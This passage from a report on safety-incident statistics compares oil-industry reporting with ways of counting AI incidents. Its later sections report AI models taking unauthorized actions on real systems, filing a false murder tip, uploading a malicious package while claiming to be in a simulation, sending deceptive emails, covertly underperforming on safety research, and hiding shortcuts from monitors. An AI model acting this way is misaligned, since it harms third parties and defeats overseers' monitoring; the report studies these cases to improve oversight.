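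Since 2020, most of the weights have come from 23 detailed risk analyses of Norwegian installations, while specialists set the weights of the most serious events individually. They did this for one event in 2025, when water mixed with gas gushed up through a rig's drill floor. Because a single event like this can dominate a year's figure, Havtil advises readers to look at a three-year average. It publishes the indicator as an index, with 2005 set at 100. This is sensible because the weights are too uncertain to take the absolute number of expected deaths literally.

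### What 25 years of Norwegian figures show

Precursor events peaked at 120 in 2002. Vinnem puts them at around 100 a year in the first years after 2000 and just under 40 by 2013. Leaks fell more steeply, from about 40 a year to six in 2012. The totals have hardly changed since then. Precursor events dropped to 26 in 2023, and Vinnem said the drop might or might not last. Havtil then counted 32 in both 2024 and 2025.

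The 2025 total consists of 15 well incidents, six cases of structural damage, five leaks, three ships on a collision course and three collisions with vessels serving the installations. The combined indicator fell slightly from 2024 and has trended clearly downward since 2005, although it too has levelled off in recent years.

The long decline is far too large to be chance, but it is less clear how much of it RNNP caused. Vinnem believes that the pilot report started a process that made the industry safer. This is plausible, since the report ended an argument about whether there was a problem. But there is no similar industry without such a report to compare with, and the same programme continued through the plateau. Vinnem suspects that the improvement stopped because low oil prices led companies to renegotiate contracts with their suppliers. The timing doesn't fit well, because the count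 levelled off before the middle of 2014, when oil was still above $100 a barrel. Progress may instead have stalled because the easiest improvements came first.

The figures show that a stable definition and a steady denominator can reveal an industry's progress over a decade. They show much less about individual companies. Vinnem says there are too few precursors to present them by operator, and RNNP has published company results only for leaks, with codes in place of company names.

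### Matching the denominator to the hazard

For RNNP, Havtil collects not only hours worked but also the number of installations, the number of wells drilled, production volume, pipeline length, diving hours and helicopter flight hours. Havtil says it asks only for data that companies already keep, which limits the extra work.

In 2025, the choice of denominator determined whether the rate rose or fell. The number of precursors was the same as in 2024, but hours worked rose by about 8 percent and production fell by 2 percent. Precursors per hour therefore fell by about 7 percent, while precursors per unit of oil and gas rose by about 2 percent. Neither change is large enough to mean much, but a company with a bonus at stake could have reported the more favorable rate.

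A good denominator counts opportunities for the event to happen. Well incidents happen mainly during drilling, so Havtil divides them by wells drilled. Its main report gives seven incidents for 208 production wells begun in 2025, or 3.4 per 100 wells, and eight for 51 exploration wells, or 15.7 per 100. Exploration crews know less about the rock they drill into. A company that mainly explored would look almost five times worse than one that mainly drilled production wells, even if both had typical rates for their work. A fair comparison requires a separate rate for each activity.

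Dividing by activity can also mislead if the number of events doesn't rise with activity. On Norway's mobile rigs, Havtil finds no obvious connection between changes in the total number of incidents and in the amount of work. Hours on those rigs rose by about 17 percent in 2025. If incidents don't depend on hours, an increase like that lowers the rate even when safety hasn't improved.

Havtil asks operators how often safety equipment fails in routine tests, and pools the results in two ways. The first divides total failures by total tests, so the platforms with the most tests dominate. The second averages the platforms' individual failure rates, so a platform with ten tests has as much influence as one with a thousand. If one platform fails 10 of 1,000 tests and another fails 5 of 50, the first method gives 1.4 percent and the second gives 5.5 percent. Havtil publishes both, and an AI programme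 should too, because one or two developers could easily account for most of the industry's activity.

### Possible denominators for AI

Employees' hours would be a poor denominator for AI developers, because a few people can supervise very many AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). The obvious replacement is agent hours, the time that agents spend running. Other candidates are the number of tasks completed, models released or tokens processed (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write). The two developers below are invented.

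| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 6 | 4 |
| Agent hours | 3 million | 1 million |
| Models released | 4 | 8 |
| Events per million agent hours | 2 | 4 |
| Events per release | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Developer A has half Developer B's rate per agent hour but three times its rate per release. Both calculations are correct, so if each company could choose its own denominator, each could truthfully claim to be safer.

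Agent hours are clearly a better denominator than releases for unauthorized actions on outside systems, because the number of opportunities depends on how much the agents do. A release that nobody uses creates hardly any. Releases would suit an indicator of something that happens once per release, such as starting to sell a model before its planned safety tests are complete.

Rates per agent hour are harder to compare than rates per human hour because models differ more in working speed than people do. Suppose two models each take one unauthorized action in 10,000 tasks. If the first needs an hour for each task and the second needs half an hour, the first has a rate of 100 per million hours and the second has a rate of 200. The faster model looks twice as dangerous, although both take unauthorized actions equally often per task.

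Counting tasks would fix this if developers agreed on what a task was, but one might log repairing a website as a single task and another might log it as 50. Tokens are easier to count automatically, but models divide text into tokens differently, and some write far more than others before they act. A developer could lower its rate per token by training a model to reason at greater length, and would raise it by making the model more concise.

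None of these measures is as good as the number of wells is for a drilling company. The best compromise is probably agent hours during which the model could reach outside systems, reported separately for testing, internal use and customer use. This kind of event can't happen in a sealed environment, so including hours spent there would make the rate misleadingly low, as counting overhaul hours does at a refinery.

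The four incidents that Anthropic described in September 2026 would be hard cases for this rule. The models had internet access only because of a configuration error, so the company's records might have listed those hours as sealed. The rule would have to classify hours by the access a model actually had, and developers would have to correct their records after finding such an error.

Those incidents also show how much a rate depends on which activity the denominator includes. Dividing the three incidents from Anthropic's first search by the roughly 141,000 transcripts in that search gives 21 per million. Dividing all four by the 481 million transcripts in the later scan gives less than 0.01 per million. Both are reasonable measures, but they differ by a factor of more than 2,000, so a rate would be nearly useless without a description of its denominator.

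### How little a small count can show

Suppose two companies do the same amount of work in a year and one has 5 events while the other has 2. The first company's rate is 2.5 times the second's, which sounds like a serious difference.

If both companies were equally safe, each of the 7 events would be as likely to happen at one as at the other, like 7 tosses of a coin. Of the 128 possible sequences of 7 tosses, 29 have 5 or more heads and another 29 have 5 or more tails. A split at least as uneven as 5 to 2 would happen by luck 58 times in 128, or about 45 percent of the time. Statisticians call this the two-sided p-value, and by convention they take a difference seriously when the p-value is below 5 percent. If one company had 2 events, the other would need at least 10 for the p-value to fall below 5 percent.

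The evidence for a difference between developers A and B is not much stronger. If they had the same underlying rate per agent hour, B would have 4 or more of the 10 events about 22 percent of the time. If they had the same rate per release, A would have 6 or more about 8 percent of the time. The apparent conflict between the two denominators might therefore be due to chance.

A count of zero is weak evidence too. If a developer's true rate was 2 events per million agent hours and its agents ran for half a million hours in a year, it would have a 37 percent chance of having no events that year.

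#### Telling a change from noise

Companies often care more about their own trend than about their rivals. To assess a trend, Havtil calculates a range in which the next year's count should fall if nothing has changed. In the Havtil guide's example, an event happened 6, 4, 8 and 6 times in four successive years, an average of 6. Havtil assumes that such counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events that occur at a steady average rate. It therefore expects between 2 and 11 events in the fifth year, with about 90 percent confidence. A count of 12 would be evidence of a change, but a count of 9 would not, even though it is 50 percent above the average.

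The range is slightly too narrow because it treats the four-year average as the exact underlying rate. Havtil intends it only for deciding where to look more closely, and it is good enough for that. The range also explains the apparent improvement in 2023. If Norway's underlying level were 35 precursors a year, chance alone would put the count anywhere from about 26 to 45 in most years.

Havtil reports that a few of RNNP's indicators for safety equipment have repeatedly shown a significant rise one year and a significant fall the next, with no change in technology or maintenance to explain it. It calls these swings random and misleading.

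#### What the CSB found about refineries

The CSB's complaint that many sites would have too few Tier 1 and 2 events drew on work by a statistician it had hired, which Gomez presented in July 2012. The statistician examined statistical power, the probability that a test will detect a real change. The estimate of one or two Tier 1 events a year was for a refinery with 2,000 workers, and about 80 percent of US refineries were smaller. With so few events, many sites could detect a change only if their annual rate at least doubled.

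A rough calculation suggests that even this may be optimistic for a single site. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change at the usual 5 percent standard, by comparing two periods with equal activity, a site needs roughly this many events in the first period:

events needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ [2 × (√*r* − 1)²]

Here *r* is the new rate divided by the old one. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent standard, and the 0.84 comes from the 80 percent chance. If the rate doubles, *r* is 2 and the answer is 23.

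| True change in the rate | Events needed in the first period | Years needed at 1.5 events a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tripling | About 8 | 5 |
| Doubling | About 23 | 15 |
| Increase by half | About 78 | 52 |

The site would then need a second period of the same length. A refinery with 1.5 Tier 1 events a year would take 30 years to show that its rate had doubled. If it compared five years with the next five, it would have only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the doubling.

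This is a strong argument against ranking refineries by their Tier 1 rates, but a weaker one against collecting the figures. An industry with hundreds of events a year can detect quite small changes in its total. Adding Tier 2 events also helps, as long as their causes are similar to those of Tier 1 events.

#### The same arithmetic for AI developers

Pooling would also help AI developers. If six of them had four serious events each in a year, the industry's 24 events would be just enough to give a good chance of detecting a doubling the next year. The companies' individual figures would be almost useless for ranking them. An AI programme could therefore start by publishing an industry trend, as Norway does, and compare companies only on less serious events that happen often.

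Even the industry's trend would be less certain than the arithmetic implies, because the Poisson distribution assumes that events are independent. Leaks at different refineries usually are, but unwanted actions by AI models often are not, because a developer may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same flaw. All four September incidents followed from the same mistake. If 24 events came from six faults, they would carry about as much information as six events. This is another reason to count one event per fault and to publish the number of affected model runs alongside each event.

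### Whether precursors predict disasters

RNNP's combined indicator is based on the assumption that fewer precursors mean a lower risk of disaster. This is reasonable, because a platform can't have a gas explosion without a release of gas. But the assumption is hard to test in Norway. By Havtil's definition, no offshore installation there has had a major accident since 1990, so there are no recent major accidents to compare with the rise and fall in precursors.

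Leaks are an example of this difficulty. None of the leaks above 0.1 kg a second that companies have reported to RNNP has ignited, and the last one to ignite in Norwegian waters was in November 1992. The annual figures suggest that there have been 300 or more such leaks since 2000, but 300 leaks without a fire are still compatible with a true chance of ignition as high as 1 in 100. Havtil attributes much of the absence of fires to good control of ignition sources such as sparks and hot surfaces. If that control deteriorated, the danger could grow while the number of leaks continued to fall.

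For structural failures, Havtil says it assumes a connection between minor incidents and the most serious ones. There have been too few serious incidents to measure that connection. The weights in the combined indicator don't solve this problem, because they come from engineers' models of what might happen after a precursor. The indicator is best understood as a record of real events combined with expert estimates of how badly each could have ended.

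When Havtil released the 2025 results, it warned that indicators based on the past offer "no guarantee for the future". Its other data from that year support the warning. The number of precursors was the same as in 2024, but the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations, measured in hours, nearly doubled. More than 40 percent of the workers who answered Havtil's survey also believed that inadequate maintenance had made their workplace less safe.

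The case for precursors is even weaker for AI. Engineers know most of the steps between a gas leak and an explosion, and can estimate the probability of each. Nobody has comparable estimates for the steps between a model submitting a false form and a model causing a catastrophe, and some feared catastrophes might not begin with such an event at all. A weight such as 0.002 expected deaths per unauthorized action would be a guess that readers could mistake for a measurement. An AI programme would do better to publish separate counts for each type of event and omit a combined indicator until someone can justify the weights.

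The two hazards also differ because a model that recognizes a test might behave better during it, while a detector has no effect on the gas it measures. A fall in recorded precursors could therefore mean that models had become safer or that they had become better at avoiding detection. Counting precursors would still be useful because it reveals faults that developers can fix, but a low count would be weak evidence that models are safe.

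### What a trend means when the models keep changing

Havtil tests for a trend by checking whether a count is surprising for a stable process. A Norwegian platform may stand for decades, with much of its equipment unchanged from one year to the next, but frontier AI developers replace their leading models every few months, so a developer's models are not a stable process.

Developers would rarely have enough events to calculate a separate rate for each model. If a model stayed in use for four months, its developer would need 23 events in that time, or about 69 a year, to have a good chance of showing that the next model's rate was twice as high. Only a broad Tier 2 could include that many. For rarer events, developers would replace each model before they could estimate its rate.

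A trend for the whole company is more useful, if readers understand it as a measure of the company and not of any one model. Oil companies also open new platforms, close old ones and hire different rigs, but Havtil still interprets the long decline in its indicator as a sign that the industry has become better at managing risk. Similarly, a developer's rate over several generations of models could show whether its training, testing and containment methods were keeping up with what its models could do.

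Rapid growth makes even this trend easy to misread. If a developer's agent hours tripled in a year and its events doubled, its rate would fall by a third. The developer could accurately report that each hour of use had become safer, but the public would have experienced twice as many events. RNNP publishes counts beside rates, and AI developers would have even more reason to do so, because their activity can grow much faster than an oil industry's.

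The kind of work may also change, because developers give more capable models longer and harder tasks with access to more systems. An hour of an agent's time may then offer many more opportunities for harm than it did the year before, and the rate could rise with more ambitious use even if control has not worsened. To help distinguish the two, every developer could run the same fixed set of tasks on each new model and report the result beside the rate from real use. The tasks would provide thousands of opportunities under identical conditions, which real use can't. Developers would have to replace the tasks regularly as models learned to recognize them, and run the old and new sets together for a while to keep results comparable over time.

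## Finding out how many events go unreported

Even a rate with a good denominator is misleading if many events are missing from the count. A company may fail to notice an event, or it may notice the event and fail to report it. One equation covers both:

reported events = true events × share detected × share of detected events reported

The two developers below are invented.

| | Developer C | Developer D |
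|---|---|---|
| True events | 40 | 80 |
| Share detected | 80% | 30% |
| Share of detected events reported | 90% | 90% |
| Reported events | 29 | 22 |

Developer D had twice as many events as Developer C but looks safer. If D then halves its events to 40 and improves its monitoring enough to detect 80 percent of them, it will report 29 events the next year, up from 22. The published figures would make its safety look about a third worse.

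Anyone who knew both shares could calculate the true number of events from the number of reports, but when a share is small, even a small error in it changes the result a lot. If C detects 70 percent of its events instead of 80 percent, its 29 reports imply 46 events instead of 40. If D detects 20 percent instead of 30 percent, its 22 reports imply about 122 events instead of about 80.

### Valve failures missing from mandatory reports

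Offshore wells have safety valves that shut off the flow of oil and gas in an emergency. In US federal waters, companies must report failures of these valves to SafeOCS, which the Bureau of Transportation Statistics runs. The bureau compared these reports with other government records and found that companies had not reported almost 35 percent of the known failures in 2019 and more than 41 percent in 2020, according to the National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023).

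The comparison was possible because valve failures also appear in records kept for other purposes. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Oil and Gas Production Safety System Events* (2020) describes a search of four kinds of records held by BSEE, the Interior Department's offshore safety bureau.

| Record | Valve failures found, 2020 | Of which also reported to SafeOCS |
|---|---|---|
| Violation notices written by inspectors | 44 | 7 |
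| Companies' monthly production reports | 21 | 2 |
| Companies' applications for permission to work on a well | 15 | 3 |
| Companies' reports of work done on a well | 15 | 1 |

Some failures appeared in more than one kind of record. After removing duplicates, there were 81, of which companies had reported 10 to SafeOCS. The 71 unreported failures and the 101 in the mandatory reports made 172 known failures, so companies had not reported 41.3 percent of the known failures to SafeOCS.

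That percentage is probably too low, because the 172 don't include failures that appear in none of these records. The inspectors' notices suggest a much larger gap, since companies had reported only 16 percent of the failures in them.

In the equation's terms, much of this loss came after detection. Three of the four kinds of records come from the companies, so somebody at the company often knew about the failure and had already told the government in another document. A company trying to hide a broken valve would be unlikely to describe it in a permit application, so some of the gap probably comes from oversight or confusion about which form to send.

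The bureau also searched more widely in 2020 than in 2019, which could have made reporting look worse, but the effect was small. The new source, permit applications, added only three failures that appeared nowhere else. Without those three, the missing share would have been about 40 percent.

Even without other records, a collector can look for signs of underreporting by checking which companies report nothing. Only 14 of the 46 companies with active wells reported a valve failure in 2020, and those 14 had 58 percent of the wells. If valves failed equally often on the remaining wells, the other 32 companies should have had about 73 failures together. At that rate, one of these companies with an average number of wells would have had about a 10 percent chance of having no failures, and it would be practically impossible for all 32 to have none. Their true rate may have been lower, for example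 if more of their wells were idle, but the collector would still know which companies to contact first.

Well control equipment, which prevents blowouts, has the same problem as valves. Companies must report its failures too, but for 2020, fewer than half of the active rigs using surface systems sent in reports, compared with 85 percent of those using subsea systems, according to the blog Bud's Offshore Energy. SafeOCS revised the reporting form in January 2026, partly to make the reports more complete.

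### When companies or inspectors look harder

A valve can leak unnoticed until someone tests it, so more testing finds more failures. US rules generally require tests every month for surface valves and every six months for valves below the seabed. To account for this difference, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics divides failures by the estimated number of tests instead of the number of valves.

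In 2020, low demand during the pandemic led companies to shut many wells, and idle wells may need fewer tests. Nobody knew exactly how many tests had taken place, so the bureau's failure rate for the most common surface valve depended on an assumption. The rate was about 0.16 percent per test if companies tested every valve monthly, and more than double that, about 0.36 percent, if they tested the valves on idle wells only once that year.

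The number of recorded violations can also depend on how thoroughly inspectors look. BSEE (2024) reported that violations per inspection visit rose back to their historical range once pandemic travel restrictions eased, which let inspectors make more visits and spend longer on each well operation. The rate per visit accounts for the number of inspections but not for their length.

A clearer definition can also raise the number of events reported. In 2019 BSEE clarified that evidence of a reportable fire can include soot, charring, melting or a smell. Companies reported 77 offshore fires in 2018, 84 in 2019, 87 in 2020 and 117 in 2021, even though the number of platforms in the Gulf of Mexico fell by about an eighth over the period. According to the National Academies, BSEE attributes the rise in the fire rate to the clarified definition and to minor fires, such as kitchen grease fires and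 controlled fires during welding and other hot work.

BSEE may be right, but the timing fits only loosely, because the largest increase came two years after the clarification. Companies may have been slow to change how they reported, or there may have been more fires. It is too late to recount, because companies never wrote down some of the scorch marks from 2018. If the form had included a box for fires that left only soot or a smell, BSEE could have told the two explanations apart. An AI programme should add a box like that whenever it clarifies a definition.

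### What AI developers fail to notice

Permits and inspectors' notices contain evidence of valve failures, but most evidence of an unwanted action by an AI model is in the developer's own logs. The share of unwanted actions that are detected therefore depends largely on how well the developer monitors its models.

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled out the form, indicating that it might have information about a case (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the tip.

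The police had the tip in their records all along, but it was marked as spam and never forwarded. The label kept the tip from wasting a detective's time, but it also made it less likely that anyone outside Anthropic would notice what had happened. Even someone who read the tip might have taken it for an ordinary hoax.

A delay like this could easily put an event in the wrong year or leave it out of the published figures. Companies should report the date of each event, the date they detected it and the date they told those affected, so that the collector can tell slow detection from slow reporting. The collector would also have to revise old totals, as SafeOCS does.

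Some delays are much longer. The fourth of the unauthorized-access incidents that Anthropic described in September 2026 took place in January, but the company did not identify it until August. The search that found the first three began after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had reached Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Without that disclosure, Anthropic might have gone on reporting zero incidents for some time. Anthropic's October report still covered only cases it had identified "to date".

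#### Monitors that miss events

Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents from its first search. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. A second new type of monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. Three incidents are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the miss is important because the same reasoning that accompanied the harmful action also led the monitor to overlook it.

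*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a behavior that is even harder to count. The company reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. Models often fail at hard tasks, so a single poor result looks ordinary, and a programme that counts events would probably not record it. A pattern becomes visible only when someone compares many results, and even then nobody can tell which failures were deliberate.

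Training can also remove the evidence that monitors rely on. In the run that Google described in October 2026, the model stated its shortcuts less often after openly stated shortcuts were penalized, but this does not establish that it took fewer of them.

Other events go undetected because no monitor is running. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says the company's August report includes an instance of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources. The share of events detected in such work could be close to zero.

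Developers should report their monitoring coverage beside their event counts. Coverage could be the share of agent hours with outside access that a monitor reviewed. If Developer D monitors 60 percent of those hours and its monitors catch half of the events in them, it detects 30 percent of all events, assuming that events are equally common in the unmonitored hours. Coverage is fairly easy to measure from computer records, but the share of events that monitors catch in monitored hours is much harder to establish.

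### Checking a developer's count

#### Reading a sample of logs

The simplest check is for people to read a random sample of the transcripts that the monitors did not flag. This works well for common events. If reviewers read 1,000 of these transcripts and find minor events in 20, about 2 percent of all unflagged transcripts probably contain minor events. Among 100,000 unflagged transcripts, the monitors would have missed about 2,000 with such events. If they had correctly flagged 3,000 others, they would have detected about 60 percent of the transcripts with minor events.

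Small random samples are poor at detecting rare events. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and find no events, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. In its wider search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. A rate of 1 in 1,000 among the remaining 472 million would mean about 472,000 events. To rule out a rate as low as one in a million, reviewers would have to read about three million transcripts and find no events.

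Reviewers can do better by concentrating on transcripts where an event was possible. For unauthorized actions on outside systems, those are the ones where the model had internet access. People could read a sample of these 9.2 million transcripts to check Claude's decisions, and a smaller sample of the rest to check that the first scan had recognized internet access correctly.

Auditors could also plant known events in the logs. If they plant 100 altered transcripts and the monitors detect 80, the detection rate for that kind of event is about 80 percent, give or take eight points. This is probably the best way to estimate the share of events detected, but the estimate is likely to be too high because auditors can plant only the kinds of events they have thought of.

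Anthropic's wider search also served as a small test of this kind, because it found the four known incidents again. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. Anthropic also knew about all four when it designed the search.

#### Bringing in outsiders

By September 2026, Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate the four incidents independently. METR could also see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks.

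Anthropic was still gathering files for METR's investigation when it found the transcripts that its first search had missed, and through them the fourth incident. Preparing for an audit can evidently improve a count, whatever the auditor later finds. But an auditor who sees only the files the developer gathered can miss whatever the developer missed. It would be better to give the auditor a complete list of model runs, drawn from computing or billing records, and let the auditor choose which to read.

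Outside testers can also detect events in their own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 test runs, and that these affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) lists fake GitHub identities and deceptive emails among these actions. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into a real website in a case found by Irregular, an outside testing partner.

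The institute had asked the model to attack a simulated network, deliberately left internet access on and tested it without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so nine in 43 is not an estimate of how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. The 43 runs are few enough for people to study closely, but testers have no similar view of what happens inside the developer, where the model does most of its work before release.

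#### Asking people what they saw

Employees can notice things that monitors weren't designed to find. OpenAI's staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, which the monitors mostly missed. In another case, Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that contractors had exploited a flaw to access models outside their assigned work. The access path had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

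Reports from people are a poor basis for estimating how often events occur, because they depend on who was watching and whether that person spoke up. They are more useful for discovering a new kind of event, which the developer can then look for in all its logs. The developer should record how it found each event. If staff and outsiders keep finding events before the monitors do, the monitors' count is probably far too low.

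### Estimating the total from two searches

Comparing two independent searches gives an estimate of how many events both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Suppose one team searches a developer's logs and finds 60 events, another team finds 40, and 20 events are on both lists.

The second team's 40 events serve as a test of the first team, which found 20 of them, or half. If the first team found half of all events, its 60 must be half of the total, so there were about 120. The general formula is:

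estimated total = events found by first search × events found by second search ÷ events found by both

The two teams found 80 different events, so about 40 remain undiscovered. This estimate is fairly rough even if all its assumptions hold, because the teams had only 20 events in common. A reasonable range for the total number of events is about 90 to 150.

Both teams must also use the same rule for counting repeated events, or the overlap means nothing.

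A more serious difficulty is that the searches have to be independent, so that an event found by one is no more or less likely to be found by the other. If both searches tend to miss the same events, the formula underestimates the total. Suppose there are 200 events, of which 100 are easy to find and 100 are hard. Each search independently finds 80 percent of the easy events and 10 percent of the hard ones, or 90 in all. On average, both searches find the same 64 easy events and one hard event. The formula then gives 90 × 90 ÷ 65, or about 125 events instead of 200. The estimate is too low because the large overlap among easy events makes it look as if the searches found nearly everything.

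Copying events from one list to another has the same effect. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes three breaches that Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier. If a public list contains only events that a developer has announced, every event on it will also be on the developer's list, and the formula will give zero as the number of events the developer missed.

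The formula can also overestimate. For the offshore valves, it gives 101 × 81 ÷ 10, or about 818 failures in 2020, compared with the 172 known ones, which would mean companies reported only about one failure in eight. The figure is probably too high, because the lists tend to cover different failures. Most of those reported to SafeOCS were in valves at the surface, while the permit applications and reports of well work mostly list valves below the seabed. Some companies may also have thought that a violation notice made a separate report unnecessary. Either would reduce the overlap and raise the estimate. The true number could be well above 172, but we can't tell how far above from these lists.

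Anthropic's two searches can't support an estimate either. The first found three serious incidents and the second found four, including those three, so the formula gives a total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3, or four. But the same company ran both searches, used AI to do much of the reading each time, and already knew about the four incidents when it began the second search.

A useful second search would draw on different evidence from the first. One team could read transcripts. Another team, without seeing the first team's results, could examine complaints from website owners and records of network traffic leaving the developer's systems. Network records could show that a model had contacted a police website, regardless of what the model wrote about it or whether a monitor read the transcript. They would not help detect covert underperformance, which need not involve any outside system.

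## An industry association as the collector

Somebody has to receive the companies' counts, check them and decide how much to publish. Two trade associations do this for US refining. The American Petroleum Institute's (API's) results for 2025 cover 92 refineries with 94 percent of the country's refining capacity, which is a very high response for a voluntary survey. The results contain only industry totals, although API told the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in 2012 that it expected to publish results by company starting with the 2014 figures.

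### A year's figures at API and AFPM

Early each year, API asks member and non-member companies for the previous year's events. Companies leave major construction out of the hours they report, so building a new unit doesn't lower a company's rate. The other association, American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), uses the same spreadsheet, and a company that takes part in both surveys submits its figures only once.

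A company that is unsure how to classify an event can ask the American Petroleum Institute (API) before it submits its data, but there seems to be less checking afterwards. The section on submitting data in API's guide covers the deadline and the annual report but doesn't mention an audit.

API then pools the figures and sends each company a private comparison with the industry. Suppose a company had 3 Tier 1 events in 4 million hours in 2025, a rate of 0.15 per 200,000 hours. It would learn that its rate was 2.6 times the industry's rate of 0.0574. But a company with the same underlying rate as the industry would have 3 or more events in that many hours about 11 percent of the time. AFPM sensibly advises readers to judge individual companies over several years.

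The associations also look for common problems in the event descriptions. Their joint reviews have led to guidance on overfilled tanks, startups and preparing plants for winter. An engineer may find this guidance more useful than the company's rate, because it suggests something to fix.

### Fifteen years of refining results

| Year | Companies | Refineries | Share of US capacity | Tier 1 events | Tier 1 rate | Tier 2 events | Tier 2 rate |
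|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 19 | 75 | 80% | 165 | 0.123 | 359 | 0.268 |
| 2012 | 21 | 78 | 81% | 106 | 0.075 | 315 | 0.223 |
| 2015 | 31 | 95 | 90% | 147 | 0.095 | 290 | 0.188 |
| 2016 | 32 | 96 | 89% | 84 | 0.055 | 260 | 0.170 |
| 2020 | 29 | 101 | 93% | 85 | 0.061 | 182 | 0.131 |
| 2024 | 27 | 94 | 95% | 90 | 0.065 | 234 | 0.170 |
| 2025 | 26 | 92 | 94% | 77 | 0.057 | 182 | 0.136 |

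These are API's figures, with one correction to the 2011 Tier 2 rate. API's table gives 0.2861, but its chart gives 0.2681, which fits the number of events and hours. Readers can catch this kind of error because API publishes the counts as well as the rates.

API reports that its five-year averages have fallen by 33 percent for Tier 1 and 34 percent for Tier 2 since 2012. The starting point makes the falls look larger, because the "five-year" average for 2012 includes only 2011 and 2012. The 2011 rates were the highest in the series, and API had set that year aside for validating data while companies were still learning the definitions. The falls are 26 and 28 percent when measured from the first full five-year average, which covers 2011 to 2015. The Tier 1 average was lowest in 2020 and has since risen by 8 percent. API accurately describes recent years as a plateau.

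Changes in the standard could explain some of the earlier improvement, but probably not most of it. Tier 1 events fell from 147 in 2015 to 84 in 2016, the year API raised the threshold for fire damage. That change moved some fires into Tier 2, yet Tier 2 events fell as well.

API also warns that a change from one year to the next is not usually a reliable sign of better or worse performance. This holds for the latest Tier 1 figures, where a drop from 90 events to 77 could easily be chance. The drop in Tier 2 events from 234 to 182 is less likely to be chance, because a change that large would happen only about 2 percent of the time if the underlying rate had stayed the same. Even so, someone who compares 14 pairs of years should expect an unusual result now and then.

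#### The refiners missing from API's early figures

In July 2012, API told the CSB that 21 companies with 82 refineries and 91 percent of US capacity had reported their 2011 figures. API's current table shows 19 companies, 75 refineries and 80 percent for the same year. API does not explain the difference in the table. It may have later removed submissions it couldn't use.

AFPM's figures for 2011 cover 32 companies with 92 percent of capacity. Comparing the two surveys gives a rough idea of what API was missing. API's hours below are calculated from its count and rate.

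| Tier 1, 2011 | API | AFPM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 165 | 225 | 60 |
| Hours worked | 268 million | 290 million | 22 million |
| Events per 200,000 hours | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.55 |

If every refinery in API's survey was also in AFPM's and reported the same figures to both, the refineries that reported only to AFPM had more than four times the Tier 1 rate of the others. The gap was about as large over the whole of 2011 to 2014. Part of the gap comes from the rate's denominator, because these were mostly small refineries with few workers. But they still had about 2.4 times as many events per unit of refining capacity as the others in 2011, so the companies missing from API's survey performed worse, on average, than those in it.

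New participants can make an industry look less safe. API's survey grew from 24 companies in 2014 to 31 in 2015, and its Tier 1 rate rose by 22 percent. In AFPM's survey, which already included most of the industry, the rate rose by only 12 percent. Nearly half of the rise in API's rate may therefore have come from companies joining the survey. An association that is still recruiting should also publish a trend limited to companies that reported in both years.

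This problem is now much smaller for refining. The two surveys have given almost identical Tier 1 results since 2019, so API has probably found most of the missing refineries. The shared spreadsheet saves companies work, but it also means AFPM's figures are no longer much of a check on API's.

### API's plan to name companies

Keim presented API's timetable to the CSB in 2012. After the two preparatory years, API would publish more detail each year, with Tier 2 possibly a year behind Tier 1.

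| Year of the data | What API expected to publish | What the public gets now |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Industry totals | Industry totals |
| 2013 | Company results under a code | Industry totals |
| 2014 | Company results with names | Industry totals |

API met the first of these goals. Instead of publishing coded results that everyone could read, it gives each company a private comparison. It appears never to have published named results. In its guide to reporting, API promises only aggregate industry data, and its 2024 description of the programme lists the industry report, the private comparison and a one-page public summary.

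RP 754 requires every company to report its Tier 1 and Tier 2 events publicly each year, but lets the company do so through a trade association. A company can therefore meet this requirement by contributing to a total that doesn't show its individual figures. Each site must also make a summary of its own events available locally, so figures for named sites should exist, but somebody would have to collect them from communities near refineries and combine them.

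API does not explain in these documents why the plan stopped. The most likely reason is that refiners would have had to let their own association embarrass some of them. The outcome is much closer to the early draft's warning about naming and shaming than to what the steelworkers' union wanted.

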